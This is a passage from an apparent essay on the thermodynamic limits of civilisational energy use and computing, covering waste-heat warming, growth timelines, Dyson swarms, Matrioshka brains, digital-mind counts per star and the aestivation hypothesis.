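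where T₀ is today's average temperature of 288 kelvins and Q is the waste heat in watts per square metre.

| Heat released | Per square metre | Warming by the formula | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 TW (today) | 0.04 W | 0.01°C | negligible |
| 510 TW | 1 W | 0.3°C | modest warming |
| 10^16 W (Type I) | 20 W | 6°C | worldwide collapse of biodiversity |
| 2.2 × 10^16 W | 42 W | 12°C | large regions too hot for people |
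| 8.8 × 10^16 W | 170 W | 42°C | Earth begins to lose its water to space |

Balbi and Lingam took the thresholds in the last three rows from earlier studies of heat stress, ecosystems and planetary atmospheres. A Type I civilisation that ran on fusion could therefore destroy much of the life on its planet.

The formula probably underestimates the warming because it leaves out feedbacks, such as warmer air holding more water vapour, which traps more heat. Climate scientists expect a doubling of carbon dioxide, which adds nearly 4 watts per square metre, to warm the planet by about 3°C. At the same ratio, 510 terawatts would warm it by about 0.8°C and a Type I civilisation by about 15°C, though the ratio may not hold for changes that large.

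More efficient chips let more minds run on the same heat budget. At one kilowatt per brain-equivalent, 510 terawatts would run about 510 billion brain-equivalents. At the same power per mind, the trillion minds that Caviola and Saad asked experts about would warm the planet by 0.6°C, or about 1.6°C with feedbacks. On chips at the 16-bit CMOS ceiling, they would cause very little warming.

Balbi and Lingam also calculate the highest Kardashev index that an Earth-like planet could reach before it lost its liquid water, and get 0.85 to 0.9. These values must be too low, because an index of 0.85 is about 3 × 10^14 watts, which would warm Earth by less than 0.2°C according to their own formula. They seem to have expressed the limits of the habitable zone as fractions of the sunlight that Earth receives and then forgotten to multiply by 1,360 watts per square metre. With that factor, the ceiling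 is about 1.17 for a planet that starts at the cold outer edge of a Sun-like star's habitable zone. Earth starts warmer, and the 42°C in the last row of the table corresponds to an index of 1.09.

### How soon growth could reach the limit

*AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) calculates when steady growth in energy use would reach this limit and others. The time is k/r, where r is the yearly growth rate and k is the natural logarithm of the limit divided by today's use. k is about 10 for waste heat that would boil water at Earth's surface, and 30.6 for the Sun's whole output. At 15% growth a year, energy use would reach those limits in 67 and about 200 years. At 2%, which is close to the average since 1964, it would take about 500 and 1,500 years.

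Nachtrieb and Smith get 67 years by applying the 15% annual growth rate of data centres to the world's total energy use, which is a questionable step. Data centres averaged only 55 gigawatts in 2025, and growing from there at 15% a year they would take about 106 years to boil the oceans. Starting 360 times lower adds only 39 years because the growth is exponential.

Growth of 15% is unlikely to last a century, and Nachtrieb and Smith list several things that could slow it, including higher energy prices, better efficiency and a shortage of text for training. They consider collecting solar power in space the obvious next step if growth continues. Smith works for the rocket company Blue Origin, but the calculation doesn't depend on that.

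### Why the source of the energy matters

Solar panels on the ground add less heat than fusion, because Earth would have absorbed most of the sunlight they collect anyway. Earth reflects about 30% of the sunlight it receives, and a perfectly black panel absorbs that part too, so only about 30% of the energy it collects is new heat. Power beamed down from solar satellites is all new heat, because the sunlight would otherwise have missed the planet.

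Balbi and Lingam assume in their comparison that panels turn all the sunlight they absorb into electricity. Real panels must absorb several joules to deliver one, which removes most of the advantage. If panels convert a quarter of what they absorb and reflect 5% of the light, the extra heat for each joule of electricity is (0.30 − 0.05) / (0.95 × 0.25), or about 1.05 joules.

| Source of electricity | New heat per joule of electricity used |
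|---|---|
| Perfect panels | 0.3 J |
| 25% efficient panels, ground that reflects 30% | 1.05 J |
| 25% efficient panels, ground that reflects 10% | 0.2 J |
| Power beamed from orbit | a little over 1 J |
| Fusion plant that turns 40% of its heat into electricity | 2.5 J |

Ordinary panels on average ground therefore heat the planet about as much as beamed power, and panels on dark ground heat it much less. But to supply 10^16 watts, 25% efficient panels would have to cover at least a quarter of Earth's surface, almost the area of all the land.

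Computing in orbit avoids most of the heat on the ground, because only the results come down to Earth. That heat would become a reason to build data centres in orbit if computing grew to hundreds of terawatts, but it is not one yet.

### Surrounding the Sun

Earth intercepts less than a billionth of the Sun's 3.8 × 10^26 watts. In 1960 the physicist Freeman Dyson suggested that an advanced civilisation might build a shell around its star to catch all the light. According to Scientific American's *Revisiting the Dyson Sphere*, he estimated that the matter in Jupiter would make a shell two to three metres thick at Earth's distance from the Sun, with people living on the inside. Taking Jupiter apart would use as much energy as the Sun gives off in 800 years. The shell would radiate as much power as the star but in infrared light, so Dyson proposed that astronomers search for such objects.

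A solid shell would not stay centred on its star, so later designs use a swarm of separate satellites. Few people have worked out how to build one. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) argues that forecasters have thought hard about how capable AI might become but hardly at all about how difficult such projects would be. It cites one calculation as a striking exception.

That calculation comes from *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013), which proposes dismantling Mercury and using the energy from each batch of collectors to launch the next. In their scenario, automated machines start with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. A third of the sunlight becomes usable power, a tenth of that power throws material into space, and half of the material is suitable for collectors. Turning that material into collectors and moving them into orbit takes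 five years.

Sunlight at Mercury delivers about 9,100 watts per square metre, so the first square kilometre of panels collects 9.1 gigawatts, of which 0.3 gigawatts is available for launching material. Lifting a kilogram off Mercury takes about 9 megajoules. In five years the panels could launch 5.3 million tonnes, enough for about 680 square kilometres of collectors at 3.9 kilograms per square metre. Six rounds of 680-fold growth would cover the whole sphere at Mercury's distance from the Sun. In Armstrong and Sandberg's fuller simulation, the process takes 31 years, and most of the planet's mass leaves in the last four.

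The collectors are not unusually light, since SpaceX's AI1 satellite would weigh about 4 kilograms per square metre of solar panel, including its computers. Heat is a more serious problem. Pulling Mercury apart takes 1.8 × 10^30 joules, and doing most of that in four years requires about 1.4 × 10^22 watts for lifting alone. If only a tenth of the power sent to the planet went into lifting and most of the rest turned into heat there, Mercury's surface would need to reach about 13,000 kelvins to radiate it away, more than twice the temperature of the Sun's surface.

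Armstrong and Sandberg mention the difficulty of cooling Mercury's core, but their schedule doesn't allow for this much heat. With the surface held at 1,000 kelvins, the same plan would take more than 100,000 years. Better launchers, processing the material away from the planet, or thinner collectors would shorten that a great deal. Armstrong and Sandberg think the likeliest collector design is a film a thousandth of a millimetre thick on a light frame, which could need several hundred times less metal. The project might then take a few centuries, which is still very fast for its size.

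### Colder shells compute more

A computer that ran at the Landauer limit would do more work if it were colder, because the heat released by erasing a bit is proportional to temperature. A colder shell also has to be larger. In the long run it must radiate all the power it collects, so its size follows from the radiator formula for satellites, applied to the outer surface only:

3.8 × 10^26 W = 4πR²σT⁴

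At 300 kelvins, a surface radiates 459 watts per square metre. The shell's radius R is then 2.6 × 10^11 metres, or 1.7 times the distance from Earth to the Sun. At 50 kelvins, each square metre radiates 1,296 times less, so R must be 36 times larger, about 62 Earth-Sun distances, or twice as far out as Neptune. The colder shell can perform six times as many operations per joule.

| Temperature | Radius (Earth-Sun distances) | Erasures per joule, against 300 K | Mass at 3.9 kg per square metre |
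|---|---|---|---|
| 630 K (Mercury's orbit) | 0.39 | 0.5 | half of Mercury |
| 393 K (Earth's orbit) | 1 | 0.8 | a fifth of Earth |
| 300 K | 1.7 | 1 | half of Earth |
| 50 K | 62 | 6 | 700 Earths |

The coldest shell would weigh more than all the planets combined, unless its builders made it much thinner. Light would take about 17 hours to cross the 50-kelvin shell and 28 minutes to cross the 300-kelvin one, so minds on opposite sides could exchange messages but not converse in real time.

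Wright (2023), in *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors*, derives the number of bits that a complete shell could erase each second:

r = (4/3) × L/(kT ln 2) × (1 − T/T*)

L is the star's power, T the shell's temperature and T* the star's surface temperature. The last factor is the share of the incoming energy that an ideal engine can turn into work. The factor of 4/3 appears because radiation carries away a third more entropy (disorder) than the same heat passed to a solid body at the same temperature. A shell at 300 kelvins around the Sun could erase about 1.7 × 10^47 bits a second.

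For large shells, r is proportional to the fourth root of the shell's mass, so doubling the mass increases r by only 19%. Wright concludes that builders with limited material should put it as close to the star as their equipment can survive. To keep today's chips below 85°C, a complete shell would have to be at least 1.2 times as far from the Sun as Earth is.

### Shells inside shells

In the late 1990s, Robert Bradbury proposed a computer made of nested shells around a star, which he called a Matrioshka brain after Russian nesting dolls. The innermost shell absorbs starlight, computes with it and gives off the energy as heat from its outer surface. The next shell absorbs that heat, runs on the difference between the inner shell's temperature and its own, and gives off heat at a lower temperature to the shell beyond. According to *Reversible computing & MBrains*, a 1999 mailing list message,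 the last shell would radiate at close to the temperature of the cosmic background radiation, the faint glow left over from the early universe. Each shell would orbit as close to the star as it could without melting, to shorten the distance messages travel between its parts. The hottest shells might use diamond or titanium carbide.

Wright finds that this arrangement gains nothing at the Landauer limit. By the formula for r, a shell that receives heat at one temperature and gives it off at a lower one can erase a number of bits proportional to the difference between 1/T at the two temperatures. Suppose a star at 5,800 kelvins is surrounded by an inner shell at 1,000 kelvins and an outer one at 300. The inner shell's erasures are proportional to 1/1,000 − 1/5,800 and the outer shell's to 1/300 − 1/1,000. The 1/1,000 cancels in the sum, leaving 1/300 − 1/5,800, the same as for the outer shell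 alone. If the engines fall short of the ideal, inner shells reduce the total.

Computers that use far more energy than the Landauer limit, as all computers built so far do, need about the same energy per operation at any temperature. The amount of computing they can do around a star therefore depends on how much work the shells surrounding it can extract. Nested shells can extract more than a single one because each shell turns the energy it receives into heat, which the next shell out can use to do more work. Wright calculates that five shells, at 1,000, 300, 100, 30 and 10 kelvins, could do work equal to 3.6 times the star's output, while a single shell can never do more work than the star's output.

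The outer shells would be enormous, with the one at 10 kelvins having a radius of about 1,500 Earth-Sun distances. The three inner shells alone would give 2.2 times the star's output and extend only to 15 Earth-Sun distances, between the orbits of Saturn and Uranus. Bradbury's design therefore makes most sense for computers that are much less efficient than physics allows, but anyone able to build it would probably have more efficient computers.

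### How many minds a star could power

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has estimated that if people delayed settling the local supercluster of galaxies by a century, about 10^38 potential digital lives would be lost. The supercluster has about 10^13 stars, which makes 10^25 minds per star. For people with biological bodies, he assumed only 10^10 per star. For digital minds, he assumed that each star powers 10^42 operations a second and that a mind needs 10^17. For a star with the Sun's output, this means 38 watts per mind and an efficiency of 2.6 × 10^15 operations per joule, 2,600 times the present value of η.

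| Kind of mind | Power for each | Number on the Sun's full output |
|---|---|---|
| Emulation on today's chips | 14 MW | 3 × 10^19 |
| Brain-equivalent on today's hardware | 1 kW | 4 × 10^23 |
| Bostrom's digital mind | 38 W | 10^25 |
| Brain-equivalent at the 16-bit CMOS ceiling | 3.3 W | 10^26 |
| Brain-equivalent at the Landauer limit, erasing 1,000 bits per operation | 3 mW | 10^29 |

These estimates differ by a factor of several billion, but even the smallest is more than three billion times the number of people alive. All assume that a swarm catches all the sunlight and turns all of it into computation. Panels like AI1's would convert only about 18% of it.

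### Waiting for a colder universe

If computation takes less energy in the cold, a civilisation might wait for the universe to cool. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković, 2017) uses this idea to explain why astronomers see no aliens. The paper calls the strategy aestivation, the word for sleeping through a hot summer.

The cosmic background radiation is now at about 3 kelvins and cools as space expands. It will stop cooling in about 1.4 trillion years, when it reaches 2.67 × 10^-30 kelvins, the temperature of the faint radiation that the expansion itself produces. Erasing a bit takes less energy at lower temperatures, so a joule saved until then could erase about 10^30 times as many bits as a joule used now. Refrigeration can't provide the same gain today, because pumping heat out of a cold computer into a warmer universe takes work.

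Reversible computers would avoid most erasures, but Sandberg and his co-authors point out that even these must sometimes correct errors, and resetting the memory used for corrections erases bits. A civilisation with a finite store of energy can therefore make only a finite number of corrections, and would do best to use as little energy as possible on each. It might wake before the very end, because in about 270 billion years the background will cool to about 10^-8 kelvins, below which quantum effects rather than heat cause most errors. At that temperature, a joule could erase about 300 million times as many bits as it can now.

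Minds running on computers could pause themselves, so the wait need not feel long. For the idea to explain the empty sky, however, some civilisations would also have to have arisen long before humanity, spread over large regions, agreed on a common plan and defended their territory while paused. Sandberg and colleagues predict that astronomers would then see signs of something holding back natural processes that waste energy useful for later computing.

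Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, reply that there is no reason to wait. Bennett is an IBM physicist who helped found the theory of reversible computing, and Hanson is the economist who described the cities of emulated people. They argue that the original proposal assumes a computer must send its disorder into the background radiation, when it could send it into other matter instead.

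Suppose a civilisation has a hot rock and a cold one. An engine running on the heat that flows between them can power a machine that erases bits and puts the disorder into the cold rock. This can continue until the two rocks reach the same temperature. The total number of erasures depends only on how far the rocks started from equilibrium, not on the temperature of the sky. Physicists measure that distance as negentropy, and one bit of negentropy is enough to erase one bit at any time. Since nothing has leaked into space, using the rocks now doesn't reduce what the civilisation can do later.

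Waiting does help in one situation, when a civilisation has brought all the matter it can reach to a single temperature and can gain more only from the temperature difference between that matter and the colder sky. Under the formula Bennett and colleagues give for this case, a store at 300 kelvins would allow about 100 times as many erasures if its owner waited for the sky to cool from 3 kelvins to 0.03. If the owner instead used the difference bit by bit as the sky cooled, it would add almost nothing to what it could get at the start. But the present universe, with its hot stars and cold planets, is nowhere near a single temperature. A civilisation could also trap some background radiation in an insulated box and use it later as a second store. Bennett and colleagues therefore think the cooling sky is a reason to take control of more matter now rather than to sleep.

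Their argument is convincing about the thermodynamics, though they admit that their model of the background radiation is crude. The argument applies to civilisations that keep their waste heat in matter they control, whereas a Dyson swarm sends all its heat into space, where nobody can recover it. That is a waste for anyone trying to maximise computation over trillions of years, but the star would shine whether or not anyone built a swarm. Saving its energy would mean stopping the star from burning, which is much harder than taking apart Mercury.
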